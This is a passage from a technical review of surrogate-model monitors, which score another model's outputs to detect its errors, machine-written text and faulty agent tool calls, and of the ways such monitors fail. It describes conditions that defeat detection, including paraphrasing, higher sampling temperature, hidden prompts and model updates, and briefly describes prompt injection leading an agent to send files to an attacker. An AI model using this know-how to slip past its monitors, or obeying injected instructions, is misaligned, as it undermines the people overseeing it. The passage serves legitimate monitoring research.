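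A third problem is that both models can confidently make the same error. TruthfulQA, one of the 12 datasets, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, which models may pick up from their training data. On this dataset, Llama 2's confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.54 for GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. Shared misconceptions are one possible reason, but Llama 2 was also much less accurate than GPT-4 on these questions, answering 52 per cent correctly compared with GPT-4's 84 per cent.

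Other evidence suggests that difficulty carries over between models. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict one model's errors from how its answers varied under repeated queries. It also predicted other models' errors on the same dataset.

### Scoring the answer that the target gave

A monitor can avoid one of these problems by asking how probable the *target's* answer is under the surrogate. This invented example compares the two scores on a multiple-choice question:

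| Case | Surrogate's probability for its own answer | Surrogate's probability for the target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the target is wrong | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Both choose the same wrong answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the target is right | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When only the target is wrong, scoring its answer with the surrogate's probabilities exposes the error. Scoring doesn't reveal errors that both models make, and it casts more doubt on correct answers that the surrogate couldn't have found than on those shared errors.

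Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested this approach in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, using seven small open models from five families. The target writes an answer, and the surrogate reads the question and answer in one pass. Gorbett and Jana computed the surrogate's perplexity on the answer and its average entropy at the same positions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the surrogate's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73. The target's own entropy reached only 0.59, because it can't reveal errors the target makes with confidence.

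The difference was much larger with OLMo-7B as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Qwen's perplexity scored 0.90. In another MMLU test of OLMo, with Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, average perplexity was 154 times as high on questions that only OLMo got wrong as on those both models got right.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. These are averages for pairs in which the surrogate was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the target:

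| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Surrogate's entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the surrogate whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing with the surrogate's own written answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K contains the school mathematics problems used in the comparison of compressed models. On GSM8K, comparing the two models' final answers detects the target's errors much better than any probability does. One likely reason is that the surrogate computes each token's probability after reading the target's preceding text. Once the target has wrongly added 17 and 25 to get 43, the surrogate may assign 43 a high probability in the next line. Solving the problem independently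 keeps the surrogate from starting with that mistake, but writing a full answer takes more computation.

Perplexity can also penalise a correct answer for its wording. If the surrogate would have written "the United Kingdom" and the target writes "Britain", the answer may have high perplexity. Gorbett and Jana found entropy less sensitive to such differences in wording.

A more accurate surrogate doesn't always detect errors better. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between AUROC and how much more accurate the surrogate was than the target, and some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, probably because the surrogate needs to know facts that the target doesn't. All the surrogates were at least as accurate as their targets, so the results don't show how well an open model's probabilities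 would reveal a stronger commercial model's errors.

The clearest failure was on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the surrogate's perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that both models share. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which doesn't involve a surrogate, had an even lower AUROC, 0.30. Mistral's entropy, however, had an AUROC of 0.85. The wording or length of Mistral's answers may have distorted perplexity under both models.

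Two nearly identical models give a cleaner test of shared errors. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of Qwen3-0.6B that store their weights in different numbers of bits. The 8-bit copy's own entropy detected its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682. The best measure of disagreement with a lower-precision copy reached 0.684, and the difference is well within chance. Disagreement with a 3-bit copy gave an AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The 3-bit copy's predictions were nearly random, so they differed most from the 8-bit copy's when the 8-bit copy was confident, and its confident answers were more often right.

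The choice of surrogate therefore depends on what it is used to measure. When the surrogate's confidence in its own answer is used to measure difficulty, it helps if the same questions are hard for both models. When the surrogate scores the target's answer, it should be competent but make different mistakes from the target. Fitting a surrogate to the target's text, as DALD and kNNProxy do for detection, could make it worse at the second task, because it may also learn the target's usual errors.

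### False statements in longer texts

Many tokens in a paragraph of prose have low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. Early tests found surrogate probabilities ineffective for detecting false statements, according to *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The tests were part of the work on SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fault was in how the probabilities were combined, not in using a surrogate.

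They tested this on the SelfCheckGPT developers' data, 238 short biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators had labelled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. The basic score was the surrogate's surprise at each token plus its entropy, averaged over the sentence or passage. Zhang and colleagues then made four changes:

- They counted only names, dates and other nouns.
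- They raised the score of a word that depended on earlier suspicious words, as measured by the surrogate's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token affects the prediction.
- They inserted the type of each name, such as "date" or "person", before the name itself.
- They adjusted the probabilities to make up for the low ones that models tend to give rare words.

One of the biographies shows why the second and third changes were needed. It falsely states that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Olympics. The surrogate gave "2012" a low probability at first, but a much higher one when the claim appeared again, because the text had already stated it. In the true statement that she was born in 1992, the surrogate gave "1992" a low probability because places such as West Chester and Coral Springs were also plausible continuations of "Caquatto was born in". When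 the word "date" is inserted, the alternatives to "1992" are mainly other years.

This table shows the correlation between each passage's score and the human ratings, with LLaMA-30B as the surrogate:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.51 |
| Names and other nouns only | 0.56 |
| With the penalty for earlier suspicious words | 0.59 |
| With name types | 0.77 |
| With the adjustment for rare words | 0.77 |
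| GPT-3's own average surprise | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from the name types. The surrogate's unmodified probabilities did slightly worse than GPT-3's own, but with all the changes, the surrogate did much better. Zhang and colleagues couldn't apply the same changes to GPT-3 because its interface returned only its top five probabilities and no attention weights. The comparison therefore shows that a carefully designed score can outweigh the disadvantage of using a surrogate, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's probabilities were better than the target's.

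Zhang and colleagues tested 22 surrogates. Larger models within a family tended to do better, probably because they had learned more facts, although LLaMA-65B was slightly worse than LLaMA-30B on four of five measures. In early work on detecting machine-written text, by contrast, small surrogates often worked best. A monitor that checks both authorship and accuracy may therefore need a separate surrogate for each.

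### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reads them, because it acts by calling tools. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as "refund", and gives values for its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, use a surrogate to estimate whether a call is correct. The surrogate reads the conversation so far, the descriptions of the available tools and the proposed call. Its probabilities then give up to four scores:

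| Score | What the surrogate computes | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Log-probability of the argument values in the target's call | Wrong values |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises that log-probability | Values that the request doesn't support |
| Verdict | Probability of YES rather than NO when asked whether the call is correct | A call that is wrong as a whole |
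| Tool-choice competition | Preference for the target's function over similar ones | The wrong function |

Zhao and colleagues call teacher forcing and request-PMI "generative" because they measure how likely the call is as text. They call the verdict and tool-choice competition "discriminative" because the surrogate chooses between labels or functions. Only the generative scores are likelihoods of the target's output, the kind of evidence the text detectors use.

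PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If S is the surrogate, the score is:

request-PMI = log S(values | full context) − log S(values | context without the request)

Suppose a user asks for a refund on order 4471, and the agent enters "customer request" as the reason. The surrogate gives that reason a probability of 0.5 with the user's message and 0.4 without it, so request-PMI is only 0.2 nats. The reason is a common default, so it is little evidence of whether the agent understood the request. The correct order number might have a probability of 0.9 with the message and 0.0001 without it, which gives 9.1 nats. If the agent swaps two digits and enters 4417, the probability might be 0.001 with the message and still 0.0001 without it, so request-PMI falls to 2.3 nats.

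Zhao and colleagues study five target models, which they do not name. Two are from a closed commercial family and three are open models. The main surrogates are Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. The researchers checked whether each call was correct by running tests or comparing it with a reference call, rather than using another model as a judge.

They compared the surrogate with the target's own stated confidence. These AUROCs are for Qwen3-32B, and a dash means that the score doesn't apply:

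| Benchmark | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI | Target's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, coding tasks in simulated apps | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic function calling | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL v3, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| BFCL, required argument withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| BFCL, function-choice errors | 0.592 | – | – | 0.624 |
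| NESTFUL, sequences of dependent calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| xLAM, single calls | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The best surrogate score beats the target's stated confidence on every benchmark, including function-choice errors, where tool-choice competition reached 0.681. But someone monitoring the target wouldn't know in advance which score would be best. The verdict beat the target's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 over five datasets with 2,439 items.

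The advantage was largest on difficult programming problems, where the surrogate's verdict scored 0.83 and the target's stated confidence scored 0.60. This test had only 139 solutions, and the surrogate was a large open model rather than one of the cheaper ones. On xLAM calls from the three open targets, request-PMI scored 0.72 to 0.79, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the targets' stated confidence.

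The other baseline ran the target five times and checked whether its answer stayed the same. The two closed targets repeated their answers in about 95 per cent of cases, so this check gave little information about when they were wrong. On the more variable of the open targets, the baseline did about as well as the surrogate.

### The map of failures

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the most useful score depends on the likely type of error. The verdict works best when a call or program is wrong as a whole, teacher forcing and request-PMI when one value is wrong, and tool-choice competition when the function is wrong. The clearest support comes from NESTFUL, where they could check every argument separately. Teacher forcing had a correlation of 0.41 with the accuracy of the argument values, compared with 0.02 for the verdict.

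The highest AUROCs, 0.89 on AppWorld and 0.83 on difficult code, come from verdicts. There the surrogate acts as a judge, so the result doesn't depend on whether its probabilities resemble the target's. On this evidence, likelihoods alone give a weaker signal, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.79.

The surrogate's size matters more for the verdict than for teacher forcing. Qwen3-14B scored within 0.015 of Qwen3-32B on teacher forcing in all six comparisons, but the larger model was significantly better on the verdict in six of nine comparisons. This may explain why asking the surrogate directly worked so badly for Gorbett and Jana, whose models had at most 8 billion parameters.

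A monitor's performance also depends on the method used to obtain its verdicts. On basic BFCL tasks, Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers read the probability of the token it generated after the question, but 0.62 when they supplied YES and NO and compared their probabilities. On xLAM, the second method was close to chance.

A more dangerous fault of teacher forcing is that it ranks wrong calls above correct ones on some tasks. This happens when the correct call needs an unusual value and the wrong call uses a common default. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a meeting in Nepal's time zone and the agent leaves the setting at UTC. If the surrogate also tends to fill in the default, the mistake will look more likely than the correct setting. Mismatched surrogates similarly reverse the ranking of human and machine text.

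To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues use labelled examples to learn whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong call on each type of task. They then combine the scores by averaging their ranks. Across six types of task, this combination was never more than 0.019 AUROC below the best available score. A monitor that always used the verdict could fall 0.18 below, and one that always used teacher forcing could fall 0.17 below. The scores require no training, but combining them requires labelled calls from the kind of work the agent will do.

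A surrogate's probabilities can't show some errors. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents mostly fail by leaving out a necessary step, and the surrogate can't score a call that the agent never made. It also can't detect a wrong value if the correct one depends on a fact that isn't in the context, and Zhao and colleagues make no claim about such cases.

### What an operator gains from the score

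The simplest use of the surrogate's score is to let the highest-scoring calls run and send the rest to a person. On BFCL, 69 per cent of all calls were correct, compared with 74 per cent of the half that scored highest. On a sample of xLAM calls, the figure rose from 37 to 52 per cent. The score therefore helps to decide which calls to review first, but many high-scoring calls are still wrong.

It did better at finding planted errors. When the researchers corrupted one call in each xLAM sequence and allowed one review, reviewing the least trusted call led to a repair 92 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a random call. On NESTFUL the figures were 65 and 40 per cent. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, because the original call usually fitted the context more naturally.

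Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to the agent after each step and let it decide what to do next. This seemed to work well on two benchmarks until they tried showing random numbers instead:

| What the agent saw | Success on NL2Bash, command-line tasks | Success on AppWorld's harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| The surrogate's combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

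On AppWorld, a random number helped almost as much as the surrogate's real score, with no detectable difference between them. When AppWorld programs fail, they usually produce an error message that the agent can read. On NL2Bash, about half of the wrong steps in a set of reference runs gave a plausible result with no error message, and the real score did significantly better than a random number.

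### From single calls to whole tasks

A score that works for individual calls may not show whether a long task succeeded. On AppWorld's harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.39 by averaging the combined scores over each task, and 0.47 by using the lowest score in each task. The number of steps alone did better, at 0.61.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, found a similar problem with newer targets. They collected about 2,100 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and scored the agent's final action in each run by the average probability per token that the surrogate, Qwen-3.8 27B, gave it. The table gives averages over the three agents. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate across ten groups of runs with similar confidence.

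| Benchmark | Success rate | Surrogate's calibration error | Surrogate's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 73% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, office workflows | 39% | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| SkillsBench, long tasks with supplied skills | 49% | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The low calibration error on SWE-Bench Verified is misleading. The surrogate's confidence stayed close to its average of 0.69, which was near the agents' success rate of 73 per cent. A monitor that gave every run a confidence of 0.73 would have almost no calibration error but could not tell failures from successes. The surrogate was no better at telling them apart, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

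These results are compatible with the better ones for individual tool calls. An agent's last action may be only a closing message, sent twenty steps after the mistake that ruined the task. King and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in the action instead of focusing on argument values. Other methods also performed poorly. When the researchers gave Qwen the full record of a run and asked how likely it was to have succeeded, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66.

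A surrogate also needs the exact context that the target had at each step. Outsiders may be unable to reconstruct what a commercial coding agent's model read before it acted, and without that context they can't compute the scores. King and colleagues therefore left the surrogate out of their tests on two such agents, Codex and Claude Code.

### Correct execution, intent and harm

None of these studies tests whether a surrogate can detect harmful intent. In Zhao and colleagues' data, a call counts as correct if it passes the tests or matches the reference, whatever its consequences. If a user asks an agent to delete a rival's customer records, a call with the right database and command is therefore correct. Teacher forcing and request-PMI should both score that call highly, because the request makes those values likely. They would give a lower score to a call in which an honest agent mistypes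 an order number.

Request-PMI might still help detect some unauthorised actions. If an agent sends a file to an address the user never mentioned, the request doesn't make that address more likely, so the score should be near zero. But the same is true of many legitimate values, such as a customer number the agent has just looked up. This may be why request-PMI did poorly on NESTFUL, where many values come from the results of earlier calls.

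An attacker can also put instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The surrogate is given the same text, so under teacher forcing it may assign the attacker's address a high probability. Request-PMI would be near zero, as it would be for an address from the company's own directory. To tell the two addresses apart, a monitor would need information about which sources the agent was allowed to obey, which the surrogate's probabilities don't contain.

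## What makes a working surrogate monitor fail?

A surrogate monitor can pass its tests and later fail because of a change in, for example, the target model, the prompts or the language of the texts. It usually gives no sign of failing, because the surrogate computes a likelihood for any text it receives. Each kind of failure needs its own check, and most checks need some texts whose origin or correctness is already known.

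### The target changes

*DALD* reports a test of one unchanged detector, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo as the surrogate, on successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detector's accuracy fluctuated but mostly fell, with an especially sharp drop on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoBench*, measured the same problem on 29 model versions. For each version they collected 150 texts of each of five kinds, along with 150 human texts of each kind. These are some of the AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT:

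| Target | News | Stories | Medical answers | Social media | Academic writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
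| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The average AUROC fell by 0.10 between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are four months apart and have the same product name. The average for GPT-4 hardly changed, because a drop of 0.10 on news offset a gain of 0.09 on social media, and a monitor that tracked only the average would have missed both changes. With 150 texts of each kind, chance alone typically moves a single AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

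Updates don't always make detection harder. The average rose from 0.80 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it was higher for Llama-3.2-1B (0.94) than for the larger Llama-3.1-8B (0.90). Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to detectors that fit well-known model versions too closely. That explains the losses of trained classifiers better than those of Fast-DetectGPT, which isn't trained on example texts. However, its developers did choose the surrogate by testing it on older models.

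*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) tested Binoculars on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that it fails on the newer ones. Fitting the surrogate can help. In *DALD*, a surrogate tuned on GPT-4's text from June 2023 kept an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every later GPT-4 and GPT-4o version tested.

To catch an update, a monitor can send the target the same prompts every week and compare the scores of the replies with earlier ones. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a drop as large as Haiku's would show up clearly with about 30 replies before the update and 30 after. GPT-4o's smaller drop would take more than 100 before and 100 after. A shift in scores shows that the target's output has changed, but it takes other tests to find out whether the provider has replaced the model itself.

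### The monitor can't see the prompt

A target's probabilities depend on all the text in its context, including the user's request and any hidden instructions from the operator. Suppose a model summarises an article about a little-known engineer and gives her surname a probability of 0.6 because the article mentions it. A surrogate given only the summary might assign the surname 0.0006, which adds 6.9 nats of surprise. Five such names in a 100-token summary raise the average surprise by about 0.35 nats per token, even if the surrogate is a perfect copy of the target.

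Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, measured this effect. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise news articles, then scored the summaries with and without the request and the article in front of them. GPT-2 XL was the surrogate for every score except Binoculars, which used two versions of the small model Phi-1.5. These are the AUROCs:

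| Score | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

Without the prompt, log-likelihood and DetectGPT did slightly worse than chance. The performance of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars dropped less, as we would expect from scores that adjust for how hard a text is to predict.

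The second column overstates what a monitor would gain from seeing prompts. Taguchi and colleagues prepended the prompt to the machine texts but scored the human texts without it. A summary repeats names and phrases from its article, so putting the article first raises the summary's likelihood, whoever wrote it. Part of the near-perfect separation therefore comes from the extra context rather than from authorship.

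An experiment with *Glimpse* avoids this problem because Bao and colleagues put the same general instruction before every text, human or machine. It told the scoring model that it was a writer finishing an article. When GPT-4 scored text from GPT-4, the average AUROC was 0.73 with no instruction and 0.97 with the best of four instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, the average rose from 0.91 to 0.96, and with the base models Babbage and Davinci it hardly changed. Even matched scoring can fail without suitable context, and a rough guess at the context may recover much of the loss. Bao and colleagues picked the best instruction after seeing the results, so a monitor that has to guess in advance might gain less.

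Someone running a surrogate monitor can measure how much its scores depend on context by writing prompts for the target and scoring each reply with and without its prompt. If the two sets of scores differ a lot, a change in the operator's hidden instructions could shift the scores just as much. For example, if the operator told the target to mention the spring sale in every reply, the surrogate would assign lower likelihoods to otherwise ordinary replies.

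### A new subject or language

On text from GPT-4, *DALD* reports that Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J and GPT-Neo had an AUROC of 0.91 on news and 0.95 on stories, but only 0.82 on biomedical answers. The paper suggests that the surrogates' training data included too little medical writing. This is doubtful, because both were trained on the Pile, which includes a large collection of medical papers and abstracts.

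Text length may be a better explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4 for about 150 words of news or fiction but only about 50 words for a medical answer, and shorter texts have noisier scores. If tokens contribute independently and scores follow bell curves, cutting the length to a third would lower an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.78 and one of 0.95 to 0.83. Length alone would therefore produce about the same drop as the one to 0.82.

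Length can't explain every result on medical text. When *Glimpse* used GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, GPT-4's medical answers were easier to detect (0.95) than its news articles (0.90). The type of text also affects detection in cases where length probably isn't a factor. In another *DALD* test, which used 1,000 human and 1,000 GPT-4 texts of each type, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.86 on poetry and on abstracts but at least 0.91 on news, books, recipes and Reddit posts.

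Language can make a bigger difference than subject. Bao and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT's text in six languages:

| Language | Type of text | GPT-J and GPT-Neo | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Web answers | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Russian | RuATD, a mixed collection | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Urdu | News | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Indonesian | News | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
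| Arabic | Wikipedia | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bulgarian | News | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on Urdu but close to chance on Chinese. Alibaba, a Chinese company, developed the model, so someone building a monitor might well have chosen it for Chinese text. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which were trained mostly on English, did far better on Chinese. Perhaps Qwen predicts human-written Chinese too well, a problem that Mireshghallah and colleagues describe for large surrogates. But the type of text also changes with the language, so the difficulty may instead come from the question-and-answer pages used for Chinese.

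These failures show up only in separate tests of each language and type of text. Cutting all the test texts to the same number of tokens would show whether a drop in performance comes from the subject or the length. Human examples are easy to find in most languages, since anything published before chatbots existed will do, and the target can generate the machine examples.

### Different sampling settings

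An operator can also change how the target samples its tokens. Taguchi and colleagues expect changes in temperature, or penalties for repeating words, to harm detection in the same way a missing prompt does, but they didn't test this. Bao and colleagues' results for older models suggest that surrogates detect text better at lower temperatures.

The three-token example shows how raising the target's temperature can weaken a monitor. At a temperature of 1, the surrogate Q separates the target's 25-token texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Raising the temperature to 1.5, with the target's weights unchanged, moves its probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.59, 0.25, 0.16), closer to the human writer's (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The AUROC falls to about 0.93, and to about 0.84 at a temperature of 2.

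Published results may be optimistic for this reason. *DALD* generated its test texts at a temperature of 0.8. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used 0.7 for its Mistral-7B texts and also excluded unlikely tokens. Where the interface allows it, whoever runs the monitor can request replies at several temperatures and plot the AUROC against temperature. If the AUROC falls steeply, they need to know which settings the operator uses and when those settings change.

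### A threshold that doesn't carry over

A monitor may rank texts well in a new setting and still label them badly, because its old threshold is in the wrong place. Bao and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT's text by choosing a threshold on two kinds of text and applying it to the third. These are the results for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, where accuracy is the share of correct labels and guessing would give 0.50:

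| Type of text | AUROC | Accuracy with its own best threshold | Accuracy with a threshold from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Stories | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Medical answers | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The worst case was DNA-GPT, a detector that cuts a text short, has a model write new endings and compares them with the original ending. On ChatGPT's news articles its AUROC was 0.93, but its accuracy was 0.50 with a threshold set on the other two kinds of text.

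The threshold a monitor needs depends partly on text length, because the standardised curvature score grows with the square root of the length even when the average advantage per token stays the same. In the three-token example, the target's 200-token texts have an average score of 5.5 under Q, while its 50-token texts average only 2.8. A threshold of 3 therefore catches nearly all the 200-token texts but only about 40 per cent of the 50-token ones.

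Thresholds also fail to carry over between languages. When Bao and colleagues pooled the texts of all six languages in the language table, the AUROC for GPT-J and GPT-Neo fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.89, and the AUROC for Llama-3-8B fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.87. The detector then has to compare, for example, a Chinese machine text with an Arabic human one, and typical scores differ between languages.

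When a monitor is applied to a different target, poorer ranking seems to reduce accuracy more than a misplaced threshold does. With a threshold chosen on ChatGPT's text, accuracy was 0.88 on ChatGPT, 0.79 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.81. An AUROC of 0.81 would normally allow an accuracy of only about 0.73, even with the best threshold.

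### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is real, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of real cases with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 cases:

| | Real | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms are true, or about 7 per cent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08 per cent.

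Few surrogates do as well as the one in this example. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor must have an AUROC of nearly 0.99 to catch 80 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 30 per cent. One with an AUROC of 0.79, the best that likelihood scores reached on tool calls, would catch about 12 per cent, and only about 1 in 85 of its alarms would be true.

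Measured results at low false-positive rates are often poor. Bao and colleagues had a program called DIPPER paraphrase ChatGPT's text, with one setting that mostly changed the words and another that mostly changed their order. These are the shares of machine texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Surrogate | New words | New order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 51% | 51% |
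| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 7% |
| Phi-2 | 10% | 2% |

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* tests seven detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on models and subjects that were new to them. In some settings, detectors caught 0 per cent of AI-generated text at the same false-positive rate. David also found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught almost no AI-generated text at low false-positive rates.

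David adds that many tests of this kind use too few texts to be reliable. *Glimpse*, for example, compares detectors at false-positive rates below 0.1 per cent, but its mixed dataset has only 450 human texts, so the lowest non-zero rate it can measure is 0.22 per cent. A threshold set on a small sample can also give a false-positive rate far from the one its user intended. If the threshold is the second-highest score among 150 human texts, the true false-positive rate has a 95 per cent chance of being between about 0.16 and 3.7 per cent. In the example with 1 real case in 1,000, if the monitor still catches 80 per cent of real cases, the share of alarms that are true could then be anywhere between 2 and 33 per cent.

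A monitor's false-positive rate can be estimated from harmless cases alone, which are usually plentiful. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.08 per cent would take about 3,700 harmless cases without a single alarm. These should come from current use, because an old sample may not reflect new subjects or prompts. Careful use of harmless cases may also lower the rate. David trained and calibrated classifiers with special attention to the most machine-like human texts, which cut the false-positive rate from about 1 per cent to as little as 0.25 per cent while still catching 90 per cent of machine texts.

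When real cases are rare, the total number of alarms is also a rough guide to the false-positive rate. In the example, the monitor flags 1.08 per cent of cases, nearly all of them false alarms. If it suddenly flagged 3 per cent, the threshold would probably need moving. The number of alarms is much less useful for noticing missed cases. If the monitor stopped catching real cases altogether, its daily alarms would fall from 1,079 to 999, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. To measure missed cases, someone has to plant known examples.

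### Scores that run backwards

Some surrogates consistently score the wrong class higher. In Sun and colleagues' tests of log-likelihood, for example, the cross-model AUROC averaged 0.42. On MIRAGE, which includes commercial targets, the best surrogate for log-likelihood averaged 0.76 and the worst 0.35.

A user who sees only the monitor's output can't tell these two surrogates apart. Suppose a monitor scores 500 human and 500 machine texts and flags the half with the highest scores. If the human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.35 flags about 196 machine texts and 304 human ones, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.65 flags the reverse. Both flag 500 texts, and their scores can have the same average and spread.

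A change to the target can be enough to reverse the order. Yu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the surrogate for two groups of models derived from Llama 2. Developers had fine-tuned the first group on new data, and had made the second group smaller by pruning:

| Score with Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned targets | Pruned targets |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.862 | 0.392 |
| Entropy | 0.391 | 0.734 |
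| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.935 | 0.685 |

The pruned models' text was mostly less likely than human text under the surrogate, Llama-2-7B, even though the models were pruned directly from it. Entropy differed from that of human text in the opposite direction to the fine-tuned models' text, so a monitor that had reversed the entropy score to suit the fine-tuned models would have had an AUROC of only 0.27 on the pruned ones.

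Yu and colleagues found that a pruned surrogate, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, raised log-likelihood on the pruned targets to 0.795. They conclude that pruning keeps features that many models share. But Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B was also one of those targets, so some of the improvement comes from using the same model as both surrogate and target.

A monitor can also fail because people expect its score to point in the wrong direction. Baidya and colleagues describe a "critical polarity inversion" in their perplexity detectors, which used surrogates from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. Machine text had lower perplexity than human text, and the AUROC was about 0.91 after they corrected for this, where it would have been about 0.09 before. Most detectors assume that machine text has lower perplexity, so the mistake seems to have been in the direction they expected. Sun and colleagues' cross-model results mostly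 showed the opposite pattern, with machine text having higher perplexity, so neither direction is safe to assume for a new pair of models.

A small set of labelled texts is usually enough to detect a reversal. If the true AUROC is 0.35, a test with 50 human and 50 machine texts will almost always give a result below 0.5. With 20 of each, the result would be above 0.5 about 1 time in 20. A tester can generate machine-written texts in minutes, but may have to stage examples of harmful actions. A monitor that ranks staged cases correctly could still rank real ones backwards.

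### Behaviour that only the target has

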